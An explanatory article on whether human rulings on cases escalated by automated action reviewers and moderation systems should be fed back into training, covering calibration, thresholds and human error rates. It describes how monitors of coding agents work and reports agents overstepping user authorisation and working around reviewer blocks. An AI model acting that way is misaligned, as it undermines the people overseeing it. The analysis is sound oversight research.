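# Should human rulings on escalated cases be fed back into automated reviewers?

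## How automated reviewers escalate cases, and what can be done with a ruling

An automated reviewer is a model that checks requests against a policy and decides whether to allow them. A request might be a command proposed by an AI coding agent or a post on a social network. The reviewer settles most requests itself. When it cannot settle one, it escalates the request to a person, whose decision is called a ruling.

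Social networks have worked this way for years. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, automatically detects most violating posts before any user reports them, and sends its human review teams the posts whose meaning is unclear or depends heavily on context. Coding agents adopted this arrangement later. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its cautious setting it used to ask the programmer before most steps that could do damage. Programmers began routinely approving steps without reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, or they turned the prompts off. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, each introduced a second model to review these steps in place of the programmer.

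A human ruling settles one escalated case and leaves a record that the reviewer's operator must decide how to handle. Training the reviewer on these rulings makes use of judgments people have already made on cases it could not settle. But people make mistakes, and they rule only on the cases that reach them. Training might make the reviewer better at applying the policy, or only better at predicting human rulings. Much depends on how the system picks cases for escalation and what the operator does with the rulings.

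### Approve, deny or escalate

In the textbook design, the reviewer gives each request a score p, the estimated probability that it is harmful, and compares it with two thresholds. The reviewer approves requests that score below the lower threshold, denies those above the upper one, and escalates those in between.

Costs determine where the thresholds belong. Suppose that letting a harmful request through costs H, blocking a harmless one costs B, and having a person look costs R, and that the person is always right. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, approving it costs pH on average, denying it costs (1 − p)B, and escalating it costs R whatever p is. Approval is cheapest when p is below R/H, and denial is cheapest when p is above 1 − R/B. With H at 100, B at 5 and R at 1, the reviewer approves below 1%, denies above 80% and escalates everything between. If the cost of a person's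 time doubles, the range it escalates shrinks to between 2% and 60%. If the person sometimes errs, the cost of those errors is added to R, which narrows the range further.

The arithmetic works only if p matches how often requests are actually harmful, which is called calibration. If 4% of the requests scored at 1% are harmful, the expected loss from approving one is four times the loss from having a person look at it, but the reviewer still approves them because it relies on the score.

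Few deployed reviewers use numbers this explicit. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change behind the first version of Codex's reviewer, had a single threshold. The reviewer approved only when its risk score was below 80, and a timeout or garbled output counted as a refusal. At Meta, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or refer it to a review team. The reviewer in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a design for another AI agent, cannot deny anything. It may allow a single low-risk command, and anything ambiguous, riskier or unreadable goes to a person.

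### Codex Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in its own project folder and run local commands without approval. The agent must request approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as network access. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a separate model instead of the user. This reviewer receives a condensed transcript and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It bases its decision on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

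*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have been prompted about all 720.

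OpenAI uses "escalation" to mean an agent's request for wider permissions, so all 720 requests count as escalations. Here the word always means handing a case to a person, and the snapshot contains three such cases. Trębacz and colleagues report an approval rate of 99.1% on escalated actions, but those approvals came from the model, not a person.

When the reviewer denies an action, it gives the agent a reason. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the agent must then find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask, and it may not use a workaround to get the same result. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action.

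### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched its equivalent on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Claude Code can generally read files and edit them within the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier.

The first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block an action. Only the actions it flags reach the second stage, where the model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the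 two stages together missed 17%. The second stage cannot reduce the misses, because it can release actions the first stage flagged but does not review those the first stage allowed.

Neither stage hands anything to a person, although Anthropic also uses the word "escalates" for the step between them. A person gets involved after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode then pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users cannot change the two limits. If there was no person to prompt, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point. Now it does not run the blocked action, and the agent continues with the rest.

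In both designs, a case reaches the user because the reviewer has rejected an action and the agent has found no other way forward, not because a score fell between two thresholds. In Codex, the agent under review often chooses whether to take a safer path or ask the user. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe much the same flow at Cursor. The reviewer there blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, the agent works around many of the blocks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

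This affects how many rulings there are and what they are about. At three per 10,000 actions, an operator would need more than three million actions to collect a thousand rulings, and nearly all of them would concern actions the reviewer had rated dangerous. OpenClaw's and Meta's review teams get the doubtful cases instead, so rulings from either system are a different kind of evidence from the same number of rulings from Codex.

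### Rulings and correct answers

A ruling on a case can differ widely from the correct answer, which is what a careful and fully informed judge would decide in applying the policy. The person who made the ruling may have been in a hurry and left half the transcript unread. For example, in the trial behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers approved 800 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked.

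A programmer's approval can change whether a coding agent's command is acceptable, because so much of the policy depends on what the programmer wants. In content moderation, by contrast, a ruling generally doesn't change whether a post breaks the rules. Deleting a branch of the code, for example, is a violation if the agent does it on its own initiative, but fine if the owner asked for it. An approval is therefore partly a judgement about the command, which may be mistaken, and partly a grant of permission, which can make the command acceptable.

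Such a grant is usually narrow. In Claude Code, Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" does not authorise a force-push until the user also names the branch. Even then, the approval normally covers only one action. The classifier does not always apply this limit. When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions it had missed, they found that in most cases it had detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent, sometimes by relying on an earlier approval of a similar action. A reviewer trained on approvals could easily learn the same error if nothing in the data separates permission from judgement.

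The correct answer also changes when the policy does. Gomes and McPeak had to relabel their test cases, or rebuild the set, each time they changed the categories of behaviour that Cursor's reviewer should recognise. They also ran the same case repeatedly. When the reviewer allowed it six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the policy or the prompt was underspecified. A person's ruling on such a case may settle a question that the policy left open.

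### Five uses of a ruling

An operator can limit a ruling to the case that prompted it, which is roughly how Codex treats an override. Any broader use falls into one of five categories.

The first is to retrain the model with the ruling as a labelled example, which changes how the reviewer scores similar cases. Meta writes of its reviewers' decisions that "we use that information to train our technology", and says that millions of them have made the technology better. It adds that when reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were trivial or plainly allowed, a lot of their decisions did little to improve the technology. Partly for that reason, Meta now puts severe and fast-spreading posts first.

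An operator can also change a threshold without changing the model. If people approve nearly everything scored between 1% and 3%, the operator might raise the lower threshold to 3% and stop sending them those cases. Anthropic did something similar with its first stage, but adjusted an instruction instead of a number. The engineers used the 52 overeager actions to tune that stage for caution, and some of those actions came from sessions in which an employee denied what the agent proposed.

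The third possibility is to store the ruling as a precedent. In OpenClaw, a person can answer "allow-once", "allow-always" or "deny", and "allow-always" adds a lasting entry to a list that the system checks before the reviewer sees anything. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a shorter-lived version in Codex, where a user can approve a type of action for the rest of the session.

Fourth, a ruling can lead someone to rewrite the policy. The rules for Claude Code's classifier are written in ordinary prose, so a user who keeps running into blocks on a company server can add a line that names the server as trusted. After several blocks, the program offers to draft such lines in a dialog that Anthropic titles "Teach auto mode about your environment?" OpenAI also lets users edit the reviewer's policy, but for routine, harmless escalations it recommends changing the sandbox's boundaries "instead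 of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever". Changing the boundaries keeps harmless cases from reaching the reviewer without changing its standards.

Finally, rulings can be kept solely for auditing, to measure the reviewer and never to change it. Trębacz and colleagues checked how often Auto-review would approve a sample of actions that users had approved, and they continue to monitor how often users override it. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real enforcement decisions.

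The first four uses are feedback, since each changes the reviewer's later decisions. Audit is different only while the operator keeps its data separate from the data used to change the reviewer, which is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's engineers tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions that served as a test set, so the 6.6% miss rate probably makes that stage look somewhat better than it is.

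### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 300 of them are harmful. The automated reviewer settles 9,500 and escalates the other 500 to a careful person.

| Outcome | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer approves | 9,300 | 40 | 9,260 |
| Reviewer denies | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Reviewer escalates | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Escalated, person approves | 380 | 20 | 360 |
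| Escalated, person denies | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| All requests | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 |

The automated reviewer sorts requests reasonably well. Harmful requests make up 0.4% of those it approves, 20% of those it escalates and 80% of those it denies. The person who rules on the escalated cases is also good, with 440 correct rulings out of 500 (88%). Even so, 40 of the person's 120 denials are wrong, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones four to one among the escalated cases, so even a modest error rate on the harmless ones produces many wrong denials.

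In total, 60 harmful requests went ahead, 20 that the person approved and 40 that no person saw. The reviewer and the person each blocked 40 harmless requests. The last two columns are known only because the case is invented. A real operator would have only the column of totals, including the person's 380 approvals and 120 denials, and would have to work out the rest.

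## Calibration and the case for training on rulings

In the invented example, a person denied 120 of the 500 escalated requests, or 24%. Suppose the reviewer had given those 500 requests an average score of 50%. Its scores would look too high, and the operator could use the rulings to lower them. Whether that improves the reviewer depends on what a score is supposed to mean and how reliable the 24% is.

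### What calibration means

A reviewer is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(harmful | score = p) = p.

For example, 20% of the requests with a score of 20% should actually be harmful, regardless of how any person ruled on them.

Calibration is different from accuracy. In the example, 300 of 10,000 requests are harmful, so a reviewer that gave every request a score of 3% would be perfectly calibrated. If it approved everything, it would be right 97% of the time, but it would be useless because its scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A reviewer can also be accurate but badly calibrated. If it gives every harmless request a score of 40% and every harmful one 60%, it makes no mistakes with a cut-off at 50%, but the true rates of harm in the two groups are 0% and 100%.

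Calibration is also different from agreement with people. If we replace "harmful" in the formula with "denied by the person", it describes a reviewer that predicts rulings well. That reviewer would average a score of 24% on the 500 escalated requests, while a reviewer calibrated to the correct answers would average 20%. An operator who has only the rulings can check the 24% but not the 20%.

### What a wrong score costs

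The thresholds in the previous section follow a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that may decline to answer. Such a system should decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. The previous section set the loss at 100 for a missed harm, 5 for a wrongful denial and 1 for a review, and assumed that the human reviewer is always right. Under those assumptions, the automated reviewer approves a case when the probability of harm is below 1%, denies it when the probability is above 80%, and escalates the rest.

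Now suppose the reviewer scores 1,000 requests at 0.5% when 3% of them are harmful. Those scores imply 5 harmful requests and a loss of 500, which is less than the 1,000 it would spend reviewing them all, so it approves them. The actual loss is 3,000. The opposite mistake leads to a smaller loss. If the reviewer scores the requests at 3% when 0.5% are harmful, it spends 1,000 on reviews to avoid a loss of 500.

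Many wrong scores do no harm. A reviewer that gives a request a score of 30% when the true probability is 60% still escalates it, as it should. Calibration matters around the two thresholds, and the serious error is a score that is too low near 1%, because the request then goes through without a ruling and the operator gets no sign of the problem.

Real costs can be quite different. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the costs of a content moderation system from reviewers' hourly pay and the customers a company loses through undetected errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so it was worthwhile only when the model was more likely wrong than right. They also found that letting the model reason step by step before answering inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration. They instead trained a small separate model on labelled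 cases to estimate the chance that the moderation model was right. This is a modest form of feedback, because the human labels change which cases the system escalates but not the moderation model itself.

### The argument for feedback

The case for training on rulings needs four premises:

1. On escalated cases, people's rulings are more accurate than the reviewer's own judgement.
2. What the rulings teach about those cases also holds for cases on which nobody ruled.
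3. The reviewer can learn the lesson from the information it has.
4. Future cases resemble past ones.

If all four are true, an operator who ignores the rulings wastes corrections that people have already spent time making. But each of the four can be false.

Rulings can be less accurate than the reviewer's decisions if people are rushed or poorly informed, or if they also find the escalated cases hard. Lessons from escalated cases may also not apply to the cases that people never see. For example, people might deny half of the network requests escalated to them, and the reviewer might learn that network requests are dangerous, even though it had been correctly approving thousands of ordinary ones without escalating them.

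Some rulings depend on things the automated reviewer cannot see. A programmer may approve the deletion of a database because she knows it is a test copy. If the transcript doesn't mention this, the training data will contain a dangerous-looking command marked as approved, and the reviewer will probably learn that deleting databases is fine. Bachar and colleagues have their moderation model distinguish cases like this, where evidence is missing, from cases where the policy is unclear. They propose sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to update the policy or retrain the model. That seems sensible, since a ruling on an unclear policy is more likely to apply to the next case.

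As for the future resembling the past, users take up new tools, operators rewrite policies, and retraining itself changes which cases the reviewer escalates.

### Recalibrating on the 500 rulings

For simplicity, suppose the reviewer gave each of the 500 escalated requests a 50% probability of harm. People denied 24% of them. A common way to recalibrate is to multiply the odds of harm by a constant. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 24% means odds of 24 to 76, or about 0.32 to 1, so multiplying the odds by 0.32 turns 50% into about 24%.

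The true rate of harm was 20%, so the reviewer had been overstating it by 30 percentage points. Recalibration removes 26 of those points and leaves 4. Those 4 come from the person, who denied 40 harmless requests and approved 20 harmful ones, a net excess of 20 denials in 500 rulings. More rulings of the same kind would not remove this error. They would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, from about 4 points either way with 500 rulings to about 0.4 with 50,000, but the denial rate would settle at 24% rather than 20%.

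Recalibration is less sensitive to mistaken rulings when they fall in opposite directions, because they cancel out in the average. The person made 60 mistakes, wrongly denying 40 requests and wrongly approving 20, so 20 in each direction cancelled out. Had she wrongly denied only 20, the average would have been exactly right despite 40 wrong rulings. A method that trains on each ruling separately lacks this protection if the mistakes follow a pattern, because it can learn the pattern.

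After the correction, the reviewer would still escalate all 500 requests, because their shared score, now 24%, is still between the thresholds. Its decisions change only if the operator applies the correction to other scores. A request at 3% then drops to just under 1%, and the reviewer approves it instead of escalating it. A request at 90% drops to 74%, and the reviewer escalates it instead of denying it. None of the 500 rulings concerned a request at 3% or 90%, so the operator is relying entirely on the premise that the correction also applies at those scores.

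### Second judges on uncertain cases

The most detailed recent measurements of escalation come from cascades of models, with no human reviewers. In a cascade, a model that is cheaper to run judges first and passes the cases it is unsure of to a stronger model. Researchers run cascades on benchmarks with known answers, so they can check whether the stronger model is right where the first is wrong.

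*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. When JEV's confidence was below 90%, the case went to OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6. The researchers chose that threshold using 96 labelled pairs of answers and tested it on 1,610 new pairs. The combined system escalated 31.5% of the new pairs, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. It was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. For a live test on 570 pairs from two tasks where JEV was weaker, the researchers reset the threshold using 100 labels per task. The system escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%.

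JEV's low confidence was therefore a good predictor of its mistakes. But GPT-6 also made more mistakes on the cases where JEV was not confident. Over 4,850 judgments, GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of those where JEV was confident and 75.0% of the rest, where JEV was right on 67.7%. If people also make more mistakes on these cases, operators are collecting rulings where human judgment is least reliable.

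Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a more severe version of this. They asked cheaper language models to judge the items on which JEV had made its most confident errors. The models repeated JEV's mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Cascades from JEV to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

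*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) explains why a confidence score can be good at finding errors and still add little. Escalation helps only if the first answer is wrong and the next one is right. A score that mostly reflects how hard the question is will escalate many questions that the next model also gets wrong. Across five benchmarks, the best two-model cascades gained 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more models added at most 0.43 points.

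Human reviewers may well share fewer of a language model's errors than a second language model does, in which case their rulings would be more useful than these figures suggest. None of the three studies tested that, and none trained the first judge on the second judge's verdicts. They support escalating uncertain cases, but they don't show that the rulings should be fed back into training.

Li and colleagues gave JEV pairs of answers in which the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. JEV was wrong on 26 (17%) of the 151 pairs where its confidence was between 90% and 95%. If only cases below 90% confidence went to a second judge, that judge would see none of these errors.

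### Calibrating judges with human labels

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) provides the strongest recent experimental evidence that human labels can improve a judge's scores. The judge is a language model that reads two answers to a question and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Such judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers from related models. The paper's method, CaLLM, treats each bias as miscalibration within a group of comparisons. For example, if the judge is overconfident whenever one answer is much longer, its scores are wrong for that group even if they are right on average.

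CaLLM therefore aims at multicalibration, meaning calibration within many groups at once. It uses the judge's score and a numerical representation of the two answers to search for groups in which the scores are off, then corrects the scores without changing the judge. The experiment used an open-weight model from Meta as the judge and five sets of human-labelled comparisons. Each time, the researchers fitted the correction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, never putting the same prompt in both parts. They compared it with Platt scaling, which corrects all scores with a single fitted curve.

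| Dataset | Comparisons | Human label | Accuracy before | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PKU | 73,900 | More helpful answer | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | User's vote | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | User's vote | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | Verified as correct | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| MTBench | 709 | Majority of votes | 79% | 80% | 81% |

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Log loss, a measure of error that grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong, fell by about 24%. The results were similar with a second, smaller judge. So human labels can improve a judge's scores considerably, but the single curve captured only part of the gain. An operator who only shifts all scores up or down should expect a smaller gain.

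The labels limit how well these results apply to rulings. They cover whole datasets rather than only the cases a judge found difficult, and most of them record what people liked. The PKU prompts are about safety, and the dataset records which answer was safer, but the label used was which answer was more helpful. A judge calibrated on such labels gets better at predicting preferences. RewardBench is the closest to rulings on escalated cases, because people checked its labels for correctness, and its gain of 7 points was the largest of the five.

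*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) converted judges' scores into the scores people would be expected to give, and found another kind of limit. The correction held up on four measures of quality whichever human annotator supplied the labels, but not on three others, because the human scores themselves varied between annotators.

The number of labels also matters, because fitting on a few dozen can leave a model worse calibrated than before. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, fitting it separately for each of three tasks. On new items, log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 for one task but worsened for the other two, from 0.192 to 0.216 after fitting on 64 pairs and from 0.449 to 0.475 after fitting on 32.

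Setting a threshold is also risky with few labels. When Li and colleagues chose the cheapest threshold that looked acceptable on a small sample, the cascade lost more than two points of accuracy in about 45% of simulated trials. When they required a margin for sampling error, about 100 labels were enough to reduce that share to 5%. Even 100 rulings would take a long time to collect where cases reach a person as rarely as they do in Codex.

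*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to choose thresholds with a formal guarantee that, with high confidence, the error rate among the cases the judge settles stays below a limit the user sets. The judge flags the rest for human review. However, the guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will meet. Escalated cases are not a random sample, because the reviewer picked them for being difficult.

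### Learning to defer

So far the reviewer has been trained first and the escalation rule added afterwards. Learning to defer trains the two together. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer. Training minimises the total of the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases handed over.

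Training the classifier together with the rejector lets it specialise. Suppose moderators are good at recognising sarcasm but poor at spotting coded insults. The classifier can then concentrate on coded insults and leave sarcasm to the moderators, instead of learning to detect both as it would if trained alone. But finding the best combination is hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair much better than guessing, even when a simple classifier and a simple rejector could together make no errors. They therefore developed an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one that scales further.

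*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule for systems with several experts when all errors are equally serious and review carries no penalty. The case goes to the best expert if that expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, and otherwise the classifier answers. Chow's rule is the special case in which handing over a case always carries the same penalty. Montreuil and colleagues estimate the classifier's probabilities separately from each expert's chance of being right, because many earlier methods that mixed the two distorted the estimates or neglected experts who were good at rare cases.

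Estimating a person's chance of being right requires two labels for every training case, the person's answer and the correct one. In Mozannar and colleagues' example of chest X-rays, the person's answer comes from one radiologist, and the correct answer could come from the consensus of three or more others. An operator who has only rulings lacks the second label. Using the ruling for both would make the person always appear right, and the system would learn to imitate people and to trust them too much.

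In the invented example, the person approved 20 of the 100 harmful requests and denied 40 of the 400 harmless ones. If those error rates hold at every score, escalating a request costs 1 for the review, 20p for missed harm and 0.5(1 − p) for wrongful denials, or 1.5 + 19.5p in total. Approving then has the lowest cost when p is below about 1.9%, and denying has the lowest cost when p is above about 14%, rather than 80%. The 500 escalated requests had a harm rate of 20%, so on average they should not have gone to this person. Denying all of them would have cost 2,000, while the reviews and the person's mistakes cost 2,700. To discover this, the operator would need a second, more careful review of at least some of the cases the person had already decided.

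## How often human rulings are wrong

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared people with its classifier on dangerous commands, and the people did far worse. The case for training on rulings, however, assumes that people judge escalated cases better than the automated reviewer does.

### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

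The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed 6 that testers blocked.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Rulings are useful for training mainly if they correct the reviewer's mistakes. Here the classifier wrongly allowed 116 commands, and the testers caught about 5% of them. An operator who treated the testers' decisions as correct would have gained 6 corrections but marked 800 correct blocks as errors.

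However, every command in the trial was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier doesn't block everything. It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on real traffic. But the trial couldn't measure how often people would approve a harmless action that the classifier had wrongly blocked. A programmer's ruling is probably most useful in those cases, because she knows what she asked for.

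### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain that decline, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Judging by these figures, asking people less often might bring their block rate back to about 17%, which is still far below 89%.

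In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts concern routine commands. If 1% of those commands were harmful, a perfect judge would approve 99%. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, since people reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted.

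Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

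Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Some people who stop reading approval prompts still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention from individual commands to the direction of the work. If so, an operator might learn more from their interruptions than from their approvals.

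### Rarer prompts and better evidence

Escalated cases are much rarer than ordinary permission prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot, three actions in 10,000 reached the user. People might take more care over a rare request, especially if they know the reviewer has objected to it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that partly tests whether people rule more carefully when they get fewer prompts. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group ruled on all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed 8 and escalated 10, including all 7 that went too far. The group with fewer prompts approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3%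 in the group that saw everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, and going from 18 prompts to 10 is a mild change, but the results show no sign that filtering made people more careful.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, which probably helped. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since someone who lets the assistant buy $12 travel insurance may want it.

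How often people rule wrongly can depend heavily on what they see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the person reviewing it knows how the agent made the file.

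In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a bare prompt approved 55% of the violations. Those who saw the instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts organised into a linked summary approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the bare prompt to 39 with the log and 33 with the summary. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the bare prompt to 85.8% with the summary.

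Many real approval prompts give users little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, running a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A ruling on such a prompt is weak evidence of whether the action was safe.

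### The labels a learner would receive

In the invented example, 100 of the 500 escalated requests are harmful, and the careful person ruled correctly on 440 of the 500. A tired person given the same requests might deny 14 of the harmful ones and 12 of the 400 harmless ones. Those rates are close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked and the 3% of permission prompts that users reject.

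| Person ruling | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Accuracy | Share of denials that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful person | 80 | 40 | 88.0% | 67% |
| Volunteers with the linked summary in Hossain and colleagues | 76 | 57 | 83.8% | 57% |
| Tired person | 14 | 12 | 80.4% | 54% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | – |

The tired person's accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points higher than if she had approved everything unread. Her rulings would give a model 474 requests labelled "approve", 86 of them harmful, and 26 labelled "deny", 12 of them harmless. The labels still contain some information, because the requests she denied are three times as likely to be harmful as the ones she approved. But a model that learned to reproduce her rulings exactly would let through 86% of the harmful requests.

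Recalibration also works badly with her rulings. She denied 5.2% of the requests, so an operator would lower the reviewer's shared score from 50% to 5.2%, well below the true rate of 20%. If the operator applied the same correction to every score, the reviewer would approve any request it had previously scored below about 15%. With the careful person's rulings, that limit was about 3%.

An operator who had learned the tired person's error rates from a second review of some cases could undo the distortion. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, she denies

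0.14h + 0.03(1 − h)

of them. Setting this equal to 5.2% gives h = 20%, the right answer. However, her denials barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so small chance variations in her denial rate produce large errors in h. With 500 rulings, the estimate could be off by about 18 points either way, compared with about 5 for the careful person.

### Rulings that repeat the reviewer

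A person who rules on an escalated case may see the automated reviewer's recommendation first. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The ruling then partly repeats that recommendation.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how AI recommendations affect human accuracy on a task close to content moderation. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law an illegal post violated. When an AI assistant recommended one provision and explained why, 86.7% of participants chose correctly if the recommendation was right, but only 46.0% did if it was wrong. Other participants saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Their accuracy was 82.0% when the assistant was right and 74.0% when it favoured the wrong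 provision. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy most when they were close to the correct answer, as an automated reviewer's mistakes on borderline cases often would be.

Expertise reduces human error but does not always prevent it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

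Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public on identifying aeroplanes, found rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. These effects may be smaller partly because people in both experiments recorded their own answer before they saw the advice. Expertise and incentives may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, where domain experts did tasks that matched their real work, and suggests that many participants in other studies had little incentive to check the advice.

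Paying people to be accurate may not be enough to prevent wrong rulings. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure themselves, so requiring a written reason only when someone overrules the reviewer may discourage people from overruling it. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. Escalated cases probably involve more errors of the second kind, since they often depend on how to interpret the policy.

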